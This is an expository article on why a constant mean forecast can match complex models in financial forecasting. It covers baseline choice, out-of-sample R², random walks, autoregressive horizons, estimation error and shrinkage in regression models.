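# Why a constant mean forecast can match complex models in financial forecasting

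## The forecasts being compared and how they are scored

A constant mean forecast averages the training data and predicts that number for every later date. *Can LLMs Learn Macroeconomic Narratives from Social Media?* (Gueta, Feder and colleagues, 2024) compares forecasts of the next day's federal funds rate, the interest rate at which US banks lend to each other overnight. The constant's squared error was within 2% of the best trained model's. Several trained models did worse than the constant, and a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, had more than twice the constant's error.

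How surprising it is that a constant mean forecast can match a complex model depends on the kind of series, which simple forecasts the model is compared with, and how the forecasts are scored.

### Four simple forecasts

Take six daily closing prices of a stock: 100, 103, 102, 106, 105, 108. The task is to forecast the seventh.

The training-mean forecast is the average of all six prices, 104. When the target is a stock return, finance papers usually call this forecast the historical average. The persistence forecast, also called the no-change, naive or random-walk forecast, is the last observed price, 108. The zero-return forecast is the persistence forecast expressed as a return, because a return of zero leaves the price at 108. The drift forecast adds the average past change to the last price. The five changes are +3, −1, +4, −1 and +3, which average 1.6, so the drift forecast is 109.6.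 Only the first and last prices affect this forecast, since (108 − 100)/5 is also 1.6. On a chart, the drift forecast extends the straight line between those two prices.

"The mean" can refer to the average price or the average return, which makes papers harder to compare. Forecasting the average of the six prices gives 104. Forecasting the average of the five daily returns, about 1.57%, implies a price of 109.7. A training-mean forecast of returns is therefore almost the same as a drift forecast of the price, and quite different from a training-mean forecast of the price.

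Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* puts the mean and the last value at opposite ends of a range. The mean weights all past observations equally, the last-value forecast (persistence) uses only the latest one, and moving averages lie in between. Which of the two does better can depend on the forecast horizon, even on a single dataset. In *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the average of past activity in mouse brain recordings beat the last value over the longest horizon tested, about two seconds, but not over the shorter ones.

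### Price levels, returns and volatility

Financial forecasters mostly predict price levels, returns or volatility. A price level is the value of a share, an index or an exchange rate. Interest rates behave much like price levels here. A return is the proportional change in the price from one period to the next, $r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1})/p_{t-1}$, which is very nearly the change in the logarithm of the price. Volatility is the typical size of returns, regardless of sign. Analysts can measure past volatility from returns within the day (realised volatility) or infer expected volatility from option prices. The VIX is an example of the second kind, covering the S&P 500 over the next 30 days.

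These targets differ first in whether they are stationary. A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, use the strict version, which requires the joint distribution of any stretch of consecutive values to be the same wherever the stretch falls in the series. Trends and sudden shifts of level break this condition. The training mean is at least a sensible guess for a stationary series, because the future comes from the same distribution as the past, but a series that wanders may never return to its training mean.

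The standard model of a wandering series is the random walk,

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \epsilon_{t+1},$$

where each step $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of all earlier steps. The level is the running total of the steps. Two levels ten days apart share every step except the last ten, and so they are bound to be close. For a walk that started $t$ steps ago, the correlation between today's level and the level $k$ steps earlier is $\sqrt{1 - k/t}$. With $t = 1000$ and $k = 10$ that comes to 0.995. The correlation between one step and another is zero. So the same market can produce a level with autocorrelation close to one and returns with almost none, and there is no contradiction, because the second series is just the first with the running total undone.

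Real prices look much like this. The textbook chapter *Stationarity and differencing* shows that the autocorrelations of daily changes in the Dow Jones index are about what pure noise would give, with a p-value of 0.153 in a joint test of the first ten. The course notes *White Noise and Random Walks* show the same pattern for a stock's closing prices. The autocorrelations of the prices start at 1 and decay slowly, while those of the differences are all insignificant.

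The random-walk hypothesis is the claim that market prices move this way. The French broker Jules Regnault published a version of it in 1863, Louis Bachelier gave it a mathematical form in his 1900 thesis, and Eugene Fama's work in the 1960s brought it into modern finance. If the hypothesis holds exactly and the steps have mean zero, persistence is the best possible forecast of the price, and any model that beats it on a test set does so by luck. If prices have a steady upward tendency, the drift forecast is the best instead. Few economists now think the hypothesis is exactly true. Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay compared the variance of price changes over short and long intervals and found that it differed from what independent steps would produce. Still, the hypothesis is hard to improve on as a first approximation to daily and monthly returns.

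The usual explanation is market efficiency. If traders could tell from public information that a share would rise 3% tomorrow, they would buy it today and push the price up until most of the expected gain had gone. What remains is the reaction to news that nobody has yet, plus some average reward for bearing risk. This argument applies to forecasts of the direction of returns, but not to forecasts of their size. Suppose a market alternates between calm spells, when the price moves 0.5% a day, and turbulent spells, when it moves 2%. Each spell lasts several weeks, and a coin toss decides the direction of each day's move. The best forecast of tomorrow's return is always zero, but the forecast "tomorrow's move will be as large as today's" is right except on the few days when a spell ends. Knowing that tomorrow will be turbulent gives traders no reason to buy the share rather than sell it, so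 no trade would remove the pattern. They can buy options when they expect turbulence, but this raises option prices, and the VIX with them, without making the turbulence any less predictable.

The argument also depends on being able to buy now and sell later, which is hard to do with electricity because it is expensive to store. In *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025), a study of daily wholesale prices in Singapore, machine-learning models explain on average more than 30% of the out-of-sample variation in price returns, compared with usually less than 1% for stock returns.

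### Squared error and out-of-sample R²

Write $y_t$ for the outcome, $\hat{y}_t$ for the model's forecast and $b_t$ for the forecast of some baseline, over $n$ test periods. Then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}},$$

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - b_t)^2}.$$

Mean squared error (MSE) weights one large miss more heavily than several small ones. Its square root is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the target. Out-of-sample R² compares a forecast with a baseline, which is how *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) defines it. A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means the forecast ties with the baseline. It has no lower limit, which surprises readers who know R² from regression output, where it lies between 0 and 1.

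Everything then turns on $b_t$. Let the six prices above be the training data, and let the next four prices be 110, 109, 113 and 114. A model forecasts 108, 111, 109 and 114, each one day ahead. Its errors are 2, −2, 4 and 0, so the squared errors sum to 24, the MSE is 6 and the RMSE about 2.4. Here is its R² against four baselines:

| Baseline | Baseline's forecasts | Sum of squared errors | Model's R² |
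|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 49,746 | 0.9995 |
| Training mean | 104, 104, 104, 104 | 242 | 0.90 |
| Last value | 108, 110, 109, 113 | 22 | −0.09 |
| Test mean | 111.5 on every day | 17 | −0.41 |

Every row evaluates the same model. It does slightly worse than a forecast that repeats the previous day's price, though it looks excellent compared with the training mean.

The gap gets wider on longer price series. Suppose an index's root-mean-square distance from its training mean is about 500 points over the test period, and its root-mean-square daily move is 40 points. A model with an RMSE of 42 has an R² of 0.993 against the mean and −0.10 against persistence. Persistence itself has an R² of 0.994 against the mean. A model with a reported R² of 0.99 for a price level may therefore have no skill. Charts don't help much either because, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, a persistence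 forecast drawn over the actual series is the same curve moved one step to the right. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap.

The test mean needs a separate warning, because no forecaster could have used it: it is the average of outcomes that had not happened yet. It is also the best constant in hindsight. For any constant $c$,

$$\sum_t (y_t - c)^2 = \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y}_{\text{test}})^2 + n(\bar{y}_{\text{test}} - c)^2,$$

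which for the training mean of 104 gives 17 + 4 × 7.5² = 242, as in the table. A model can therefore never score higher against the test mean than against the training mean. Standard software often computes the test-mean version by default, so a forecaster who uses the training mean will usually see a negative R² from such a program, and the shortfall measures how far the average moved between the two periods.

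The choice matters for the size of an improvement as well. In *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), which deals with a panel of quarterly investment series, the gain of one model over another is +0.047 in R² with the test mean in the denominator and +0.067 with the training mean. (Within a single test window the identity above would shrink the gain, not enlarge it. An average over several windows can go the other way if gains and losses fall in different ones.)

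The serious candidates for a constant forecast of returns are zero and the historical average, and R² values for returns are so small that the choice between them matters. Suppose a stock index has a mean monthly return of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 4.5%. A model that always forecasts 0.5% has an R² of about 1.2% measured against a forecast of zero, since 1 − 20.25/20.5 = 0.012, and exactly 0 measured against the true mean. That 1.2% is larger than most published out-of-sample R² values for stock returns, even though the forecast contains no information about timing.

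The usual baseline depends on what is being forecast. For the return on a whole market, it is the historical average, as in Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008). For individual stocks, it is usually zero, as in *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025), on daily US returns, because a single stock's past average is so noisy that it can be easier to beat than zero. In volatility work, the denominator of R² is often the error of another fitted model, as in *Forecasting realized volatility in the stock market* (2025), so an R² of a few per cent means an improvement of a few per cent on a model that is already good. *Electricity Market Predictability* takes the most cautious approach of these papers, with separate scores against the last price, the historical mean and zero.

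### Splitting the data in time

All of these scores require that the model has not seen the test data. With a time series, researchers can arrange this by splitting the data chronologically, fitting the model on the earlier part and testing it on the later part. Gueta and colleagues trained on the first 80% of their data and tested on the last 20%. Lu and colleagues used the first 60% for training, the next 20% for choosing settings and the final 20% for testing.

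A random split, common elsewhere in machine learning, can make a model of price levels look much more accurate than it is. If Monday and Wednesday are in the training data and Tuesday is in the test set, the model can score well by predicting a value between the two, but in real use Wednesday's price isn't known yet. Hewamalage and colleagues allow an exception for models that use only a fixed number of past values and leave no autocorrelation in their errors. They also warn of subtler leaks, such as rescaling the whole series before splitting it. The mean forecast has the same problem if the mean is computed over the full sample, which includes the test period.

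A single split gives one forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecaster may use. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the origin moves forward through the test period, and each outcome, once known, can be used for the next forecast. The researcher must also choose how much past data to keep. An expanding window keeps all of it. In *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), the first estimates use January 1996 to December 2005, the first forecast is for January 2006, and the historical average is always the mean from the start of the sample to the current month. A rolling window has a fixed length, so it drops the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) uses a 400-month window, which yields 487 forecasts. Expanding windows suit short series, where every observation matters, and *The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that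 most practitioners prefer them. Rolling windows make more sense when the market no longer behaves as it did in the older data.

These choices change the baselines too. In the worked example the training mean stayed at 104 throughout, and its squared errors summed to 242. If the forecaster updates the mean with an expanding window, the sum falls to 172 and the model's R² falls from 0.90 to 0.86. With a rolling window of six days, the sum is 117 and the R² is 0.80. Persistence is even more sensitive to these choices. With the origin fixed at the sixth day, it is a constant forecast of 108, and its squared errors sum to 66. The model's R² is 0.64 against that constant but −0.09 against the last price updated daily.

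## When the mean, the last value or a fitted model has the smallest expected error

Under squared error, the best forecast is the conditional mean, the average outcome given everything the forecaster knows. Andreoletti (2026) proves this for forecasts of a whole future path in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* and applies it to martingales. A martingale is a series whose expected future value always equals its present value, such as a random walk with zero-mean steps, so the last value is the best forecast at every horizon. A more flexible model can only add error, because its forecasts fluctuate around that value.

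Most financial series are not exact martingales, and forecasters must estimate the conditional mean from limited data. Which simple forecast comes closest to it depends on the series' autocorrelation, the forecast horizon, how stable the average is and how many quantities must be estimated.

### The mean, the last value and a mix of the two

Take a stationary series with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the autocorrelation between values $h$ periods apart. A forecaster who knows $\mu$ wants to predict $y_{t+h}$ at time $t$. Forecasting the mean gives an expected squared error of

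$$E[(y_{t+h}-\mu)^2] = \sigma^2.$$

Forecasting the last value gives

$$E[(y_{t+h}-y_t)^2] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

The variance enters twice because the outcome and the last value both deviate from the mean, and the term in $\rho$ accounts for their tendency to deviate in the same direction. Persistence has a smaller error than the mean forecast only if $2(1-\rho) < 1$, which requires $\rho$ to exceed 0.5.

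If $\rho$ is 0.4 and today's value is 10 points above the mean, the expected future value is 4 points above the mean. The mean forecast is then 4 points too low on average, and the persistence forecast is 6 points too high. A forecaster therefore does better to ignore today's value than to repeat it, even though it is informative.

A forecaster can also put a weight $w$ on the last value and $1-w$ on the mean. The expected squared error is then $\sigma^2(1 - 2w\rho + w^2)$, which is smallest at $w = \rho$. The best mix is therefore

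$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \rho\, y_t + (1-\rho)\,\mu, \qquad \text{with error } \sigma^2(1-\rho^2).$$

Both simple forecasts have this error plus an extra term. The extra term is $\rho^2\sigma^2$ for the mean, which gives the last value no weight, and $(1-\rho)^2\sigma^2$ for persistence, which gives it full weight. The two terms are equal at $\rho = 0.5$. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, divide the persistence error in the same way, into a systematic part and a random part. At $\rho = 0.5$, the systematic part is $0.25\sigma^2$ and the random part is $0.75\sigma^2$.

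The table gives the errors as multiples of $\sigma^2$, together with the R² of the best mix against each of the simple forecasts.

| ρ | Error of mean | Error of persistence | Error of best mix | R² of mix against mean | R² of mix against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0396 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

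At an autocorrelation of 0.1, the best forecast based on the last value has an expected squared error only 1% lower than the mean's. At 0.98, it improves by only 1% on persistence, which repeats the last value unchanged. A weak baseline overstates a model's skill most in the middle of the range. With $\rho = 0.5$, a model that uses only this single autocorrelation can score an R² of 0.25 against both the mean and persistence.

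Meteorologists, who call the mean forecast climatology and the last-value forecast persistence, have known these results for decades. In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) says that work more than 30 years earlier had established when each forecast is more accurate, and finds it surprising that this work had so little influence on the choice of baselines. Murphy also uses the best linear combination of the two as a baseline. This combination is more accurate than either forecast alone, so every model's measured skill is lower against it. For solar forecasting, *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019) identifies the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon as the main guide to which baseline to use.

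Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, tested the mix on measured data. At Ajaccio in Corsica, persistence had an RMSE of 22.1% of average sunlight one hour ahead and 49.3% ten hours ahead, while the mix had 21.3% and 34.8%. On the Greek island of Tilos, where sunlight on a tilted surface was measured every 15 minutes, persistence did better one step ahead, with an error of 13.5% against 19.3% for the mix. The formulas rule out this order, but they require a stationary series with a known mean and autocorrelation, and sunlight, with its daily cycle, only approximates one. At 150 minutes, the mix had an error of 26.0% and persistence 116.9%.

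### How the horizon changes the ranking

The autocorrelation $\rho$ in these formulas is the one at the forecast horizon, so the same series can favour persistence tomorrow and the mean next quarter. The simplest model of this is the first-order autoregression,

$$y_{t+1} - \mu = a\,(y_t - \mu) + \epsilon_{t+1},$$

in which a fixed fraction $a$ of each deviation from the mean survives to the next period. After $h$ periods the surviving fraction is $a^h$, and this is also the autocorrelation at horizon $h$. With a daily $a$ of 0.98, the errors, again as multiples of $\sigma^2$, are:

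| Horizon in trading days | ρ at that horizon | Mean | Persistence | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 22 (a month) | 0.64 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 63 (a quarter) | 0.28 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.92 |
| 252 (a year) | 0.01 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The mean has a smaller expected error than persistence once $a^h$ falls below one half. The two are equal at $h = \ln 2/\ln(1/a)$, which is 34.3 days here, where the daily $a$ is 0.98. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm derive the same formula and call this horizon the predictability limit of persistence. For a series with $a = 0.8$, the limit is 3.1 steps. It is sensitive to $a$ when $a$ is close to one, so raising the daily $a$ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the limit to 69 days.

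At long horizons, the mean squared error of persistence levels off at $2\sigma^2$, the average squared difference between two unrelated values of the series. Its RMSE is then $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the mean forecast. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) gives the same ratio for weather forecasts at long lead times. The mix, however, puts less weight on the last value as the horizon grows, until it is practically the mean.

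Good fitted models converge on the mean in the same way. In the mouse brain recordings of Lu and colleagues, the last-value forecast's loss kept growing with the horizon, while the losses of an autoregression and of PatchTST, a neural network, levelled off near the mean forecast's. The study's loss function scores a whole predicted distribution, so the squared-error formulas don't apply exactly. The autoregression's loss passed 95% of the mean forecast's after 1.28 seconds, and PatchTST's did after 1.80 seconds. At long horizons, a complex model that matches the mean may therefore be working correctly.

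The first-order autoregression makes the strong assumption that the autocorrelation at two steps is the square of the autocorrelation at one step. If the two-step autocorrelation is higher, the earlier observation adds information. In an example from Voyant and colleagues, the one-step autocorrelation is 0.4 and the two-step autocorrelation is 0.3, rather than 0.16. Their forecast puts weights of about 0.33 on the last value, 0.16 on the one before and 0.51 on the mean. Using the second past value reduces the smallest achievable error only modestly, from 0.84 of $\sigma^2$ to about 0.82. Wind speeds at Nancy, in France, were closer to the first-order model, with autocorrelations that decayed exponentially. There, the mix of the last value and the mean did best of the methods that Voyant and colleagues tried.

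### When the training mean is the wrong constant

These formulas assume that the forecaster knows the mean. In practice, the forecaster estimates it from the training data, and the estimate may be wrong because the sample is small, the mean has since changed, or the series has no fixed mean.

Sample size matters least when observations are independent. The average of $n$ of them has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ around the true mean, so the training mean's expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. *The out-of-sample R²* applies this correction, $(n+1)/n$, to its estimate of the baseline's error. For 240 months of returns, the correction adds 0.4%. A persistent series gives much less information about its mean, because successive observations are similar. In the autoregression with $a = 0.98$, the variance of a long average is about $(1+a)/(1-a) = 99$ times what independent data would give,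 so 1,000 daily observations estimate the mean about as precisely as ten independent ones. The training mean's error at long horizons is then about 10% above $\sigma^2$, and it starts to beat the last value a few days later than the 34 days given above.

A shift in the average can cost far more. If the average moves by $\delta$ between the training data and the test period, every forecast of the old mean is off by an extra $\delta$, and the expected squared error becomes

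$$\sigma^2 + \delta^2.$$

Persistence avoids this extra error after the shift, because the last value already reflects the new level. It then beats the training mean whenever $\rho > \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \delta^2/\sigma^2)$. A shift of half a standard deviation lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.375, and one of a full standard deviation lowers it to zero.

The effect of a shift in the mean depends on its size relative to the noise. Suppose a volatility index averages 15 in the training years and 25 in the test years, with a standard deviation of 6 around each average. In the test years, the training mean has an expected squared error of 36 + 100 = 136. Persistence, which forecasts the last value, has an expected squared error of 7.2 at an autocorrelation of 0.9, and 72 even at an autocorrelation of zero.

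Suppose that the average monthly return on a stock index falls from 0.8% to 0.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.5%. An investor's expected annual return drops from about 10% to under 4%. But if a forecaster keeps predicting 0.8%, the expected squared error rises only from 20.25 to 20.5, or 1.2%, because the noise in monthly returns is much larger than the change in their mean.

The same arithmetic explains why forecasters of returns often keep old data. Suppose that 240 months of data precede this fall and 60 months follow it. An expanding-window mean is then off by 80% of the shift, which adds 0.8% to the error, and its sampling noise adds another 0.3%. A rolling mean of the latest 60 months has no bias, but its sampling noise adds 1.7%. The expanding-window mean is therefore still the better forecast five years after the average return more than halved. For the volatility index, the short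 window would be much more accurate because the shift is much larger.

For a random walk, there is no mean to estimate. Let each step have variance $s^2$. Persistence has an expected squared error of $hs^2$ at horizon $h$, the variance of the steps still to come. The training mean has that error too, plus the squared distance between the last value and the average of the whole path, which for a long walk of $n$ steps averages about $ns^2/3$. Its total error is therefore about

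$$\left(\frac{n}{3} + h\right)s^2.$$

After 1,000 days of data, the training mean's error is about 334 times that of persistence for the next day and still 2.3 times as large for a year ahead. It is larger at every horizon, and more training data increases the mean's error because the average then includes older values.

One-day forecasts make it hard to tell a random walk from a very persistent series, because the last value is a good forecast for both. In an autoregression with $a = 0.98$, its one-day error is within 1% of the best possible, and in a random walk it is the best forecast. A year ahead, the last value has about twice the error of the known mean in the autoregression, but less than half the error of the training mean in the random walk. Comparing models only one day ahead therefore gives little evidence about which baseline to trust over a year.

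### The cost of estimating a relationship

In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) write a model's out-of-sample MSE as irreducible noise plus estimation error. Better predictors can leave less noise, but every coefficient the model must learn adds estimation error. The constant forecast's main advantage over a fitted model is that it has very little estimation error.

Even the choice between zero and the historical average involves this trade-off. For a return with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ when forecasting zero and $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$ when forecasting the average of $n$ past returns. The average is better only if $n > (\sigma/\mu)^2$. With a monthly mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 4.5%, that takes more than 81 months. For a single stock with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 15%, it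 takes more than 225 months, or nearly 19 years. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) uses a zero baseline for its main results to avoid the noise in the historical mean. Its R² values are generally lower against the historical mean, so for its industry portfolios the mean was usually the harder baseline to beat.

As a general rule, using a single estimated quantity lowers the expected squared error only if its true size exceeds its standard error. *Improving Uncertain Climate Forecasts Using a New Minimum Mean Square Error Estimator* (2009) reaches this rule for predicted changes in climate, where using an uncertain prediction is better than ignoring it only if its signal-to-noise ratio is above one. In the mix of mean and last value, an estimated autocorrelation is therefore worth using only if the true $\rho$ is larger in size than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A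 daily return autocorrelation of 0.03 would need more than 1,100 days of data to meet this condition.

A regression with several predictors pays this cost for each of them. Let the regression have $k$ predictors and an intercept, fitted by least squares to $n$ observations, and let $R^2$ be the true share of the outcome's variance that the best coefficients would explain. A forecaster who knew those coefficients would have an error of $(1-R^2)\sigma^2$. To see what it costs to estimate them, scale each predictor to mean zero and variance one and suppose that the predictors are uncorrelated. Each estimated coefficient has a variance of about $(1-R^2)\sigma^2/n$, and its mistakes add the same amount to the average squared forecast error. With the intercept included,

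$$\text{MSE of regression} \approx (1-R^2)\,\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k+1}{n}\right), \qquad \text{MSE of training mean} \approx \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The intercept costs roughly as much as the training mean does, so it nearly cancels. The regression has the smaller error only if

$$R^2 > \frac{k}{n}, \text{ approximately.}$$

For 10 predictors and 240 months the threshold is about 4%.

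In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) derives a more exact version for leave-one-out testing, in which the researcher predicts each observation from a regression fitted to all the others. The threshold for this case is 5.0%. It is higher because the baseline is the mean of the full sample, which includes the observation being predicted. If the mean also leaves out that observation, the same algebra gives $k/(n-1)$, or 4.2%, which is also the average R² that 10 useless predictors would achieve in the training data.

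With that baseline, and no observations with unusual influence on the fit, the expected out-of-sample R² is approximately

$$1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}.$$

The next table applies the formula to 240 months.

| True R² | Expected R² in the training data, 10 predictors | Expected out-of-sample R², 10 predictors | Expected out-of-sample R², 1 predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | −4.4% | −0.4% |
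| 1% | 5.1% | −3.3% | 0.6% |
| 4.2% | 8.2% | 0 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 13.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |

The second row is the realistic one for monthly stock returns, where a true R² of 1% would already be valuable. The ten predictors together explain 1% of the variance but appear to explain 5.1% in training, and the regression does worse than the mean by 3.3% on new data. A forecaster who knew the true coefficients would gain 1%, but estimating them from 240 months of data adds error more than four times as large as that gain. A regression on a single predictor would beat the mean if that predictor contained the whole signal and the researcher knew in advance to choose it. With ten predictors, the regression would need more than 1,000 months of data, about 83 years, to match the mean.

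A negative out-of-sample R² is therefore weak evidence that predictors are useless. Chen and colleagues turn the argument around to bound the true R² from below:

$$R^2_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{R^2_{\text{OOS}} + L}{1 + L},$$

where $L$ measures how strongly the fitted model passes training noise into its forecasts. It depends on the predictors and the fitting method, and it grows with the number of predictors per observation. In the worked case $L$ is about 4.4%, and putting in the score of −3.3% gives back the true 1%. The bound holds for large samples, and their version of out-of-sample R² uses a forecast of zero as the baseline. A bound of this kind may show that a signal exists, but the forecaster still has the model that lost to the mean.

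The $k/n$ rule assumes a linear relationship with the same coefficients in the training and test periods, independent errors of equal variance, and predictors that the researcher chose before looking at the outcomes. Financial data fit none of these assumptions well. If the coefficients drift, a regression fitted to old data estimates a relationship that no longer holds. If the researcher picks the best 10 predictors out of 100 candidates, the search has fitted far more than 10 quantities to the noise, which raises the threshold. Tipton's derivation is for independent observations, not time series, but Tipton cites work by Zevallos and Rubesam that derives the expected out-of-sample R² of return forecasts with rolling and expanding windows.

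The simple rule also assumes that no small group of observations dominates the fit. Statisticians call an observation's potential influence on the fit its leverage, which is high when its predictor values are far from the rest. Tipton measures how evenly leverage is spread across a dataset with an efficiency factor that equals 1 when the spread is perfectly even. In an example with 100 observations and 10 predictors, skewed predictors lowered the factor to 0.75, and predictors that were both skewed and correlated lowered it to 0.55. If the 240-month regression had factors that low, Tipton's threshold would rise from 5.0% to 6.4% and 8.4%, respectively. Many financial predictors take extreme values in a few crisis months, a pattern that concentrates leverage.

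Tipton's main illustration is a study that tried to predict how sociable 620 people were from their smartphone use. With 100 predictors, least squares needed a true R² of at least 36% to beat the mean, because leverage was so uneven. Estimates from the data ranged from 7% to 20%. The regression predicted worse than the mean, with an out-of-sample R² of −0.17. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.24 with the outcomes. They ranked people sensibly but were spread much too widely around the average.

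A regression that passes the threshold can still forecast worse than the mean in a given sample, because the rule concerns expected error. Tipton notes that a regression exactly at break-even beats the mean in only about half of samples. In *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, linear regressions forecast returns with larger squared error than the historical average (a negative R²) at every number of predictors tried. Under absolute error, which penalises large misses less, they beat the historical average only with one or two predictors.

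The true R² a model needs to beat the mean also depends on how the researcher fits it. On the smartphone data with 100 predictors, ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, needed only 2.5%. It scored 0.08 out of sample, while least squares did worse than the mean with the same predictors.

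## How linear, regularised, kernel, tree and neural models end up near the mean

Write $m(x)$ for the average outcome when the inputs equal $x$. The outcome is then $y = m(x) + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ averages zero at every value of the inputs. For any forecast $f(x)$,

$$E[(y-f(x))^2] = E[\epsilon^2] + 2E[\epsilon\,(m(x)-f(x))] + E[(m(x)-f(x))^2].$$

Given the inputs, $m(x)-f(x)$ is fixed and the noise averages zero, so the middle term vanishes. The noise term $E[\epsilon^2]$ is the same for every forecast. The conditional mean, $f(x) = m(x)$, therefore has the smallest expected squared error, and any other forecast's error is larger by its average squared distance from $m(x)$.

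If the inputs carry no information about the target, $m(x)$ is a constant $\mu$ and the expected error is $\sigma^2 + E[(f(x)-\mu)^2]$. A model can then match the mean forecast only by ignoring its inputs. If its forecasts vary, its expected error increases by at least their variance.

*Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) proves that when inputs and target are independent, no forecast beats the best constant under any convex loss, not just squared error. The best constant is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. Under either loss, the best constant can also be unbeatable when the inputs and target are dependent. In the earlier example of calm and turbulent spells, knowing the current spell helps to predict the size of tomorrow's return but not its direction. A model's failure to beat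 the mean under squared error is therefore no evidence that its inputs are useless for forecasting volatility.

Gressmann, Király and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2019) that a constant is also a better baseline than a model trained on shuffled data. Shuffling breaks the link between each input and its own outcome, but they construct a case where an algorithm can still learn the link. The input and outcome are both 1 in two-thirds of cases and both −1 in the rest, so an algorithm that pairs the most common input with the most common outcome learns the right rule even from shuffled data.

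### How much a good forecast should vary

Most financial inputs carry a little information, so the best forecast is not quite constant. Let $r$ be the correlation between forecast and outcome, and let $a$ be the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes. If the forecasts are right on average, their R² against the mean is

$$R^2 = 2ar - a^2.$$

$R^2$ is largest at $a = r$, where it equals $r^2$, and it turns negative once $a$ exceeds $2r$. A return forecast with a correlation of 0.05 should therefore vary 5% as much as returns do. If it varies more than 10% as much, it is less accurate than the mean, even though it correlates with returns. Tipton's smartphone regression had this problem. Its correlation of 0.24 and $R^2$ of −0.17 fit the formula if its predictions varied about 0.72 times as much as the outcomes, which is three times the ratio that maximises $R^2$.

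Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, prove that $a = r$ for any forecast rescaled to minimise squared error. They also show that $r$ cannot exceed the square root of the predictable share of the variance. If 1% of the variance in returns is predictable, even a perfect model's forecasts would vary only a tenth as much as the returns and would look like a flat line on a chart.

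### Least squares, ridge and lasso

A linear regression forecasts an intercept plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Least squares sets the coefficients to minimise squared error on the training data. A useless input almost always correlates slightly with the target by chance, so it gets a small coefficient instead of zero. These coefficients move the forecasts away from the mean and add the error of about $k/n$ derived earlier.

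Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j \beta_j^2$. With uncorrelated inputs of mean zero and variance one, each ridge coefficient is the least-squares coefficient times $n/(n+\lambda)$. The penalty normally leaves out the intercept, so a larger $\lambda$ pulls the forecasts towards the training mean, though they never reach it. Without an intercept, the forecasts shrink towards zero instead. When inputs are correlated, ridge shrinks most in the directions where the training inputs vary least.

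Weak signals need a lot of shrinkage. The earlier regression with ten predictors, 240 months and a true R² of 1% did worse than the mean by 3.3%. Multiply all its slopes by a factor $c$. The formula for R² then gives approximately

$$R^2 \approx 2c\,(0.010) - c^2\,(0.051),$$

where 0.051 is the 1% signal plus about 4.1% of estimation error. The best factor is 0.195, which corresponds to $\lambda \approx 990$ and an expected R² of about +0.2%. With any factor above 0.39, or $\lambda$ below about 375, the regression still loses to the mean. So even ideal shrinkage recovers only a fifth of the available 1%, and in practice the researcher has to estimate the right penalty from the same noisy data.

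In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) derives a boundary of this kind for ridge regression on many random nonlinear functions of the inputs, with a forecast of zero as the baseline. Below a certain penalty, the model cannot beat zero at any signal-to-noise ratio. Above it, the penalty needed to beat zero falls as the signal gets stronger. If the relationship between inputs and returns drifts after training, the model needs a stronger signal to beat zero. Laguerre also finds that if the true coefficients are spread evenly over all directions, the model cannot beat zero at any penalty.

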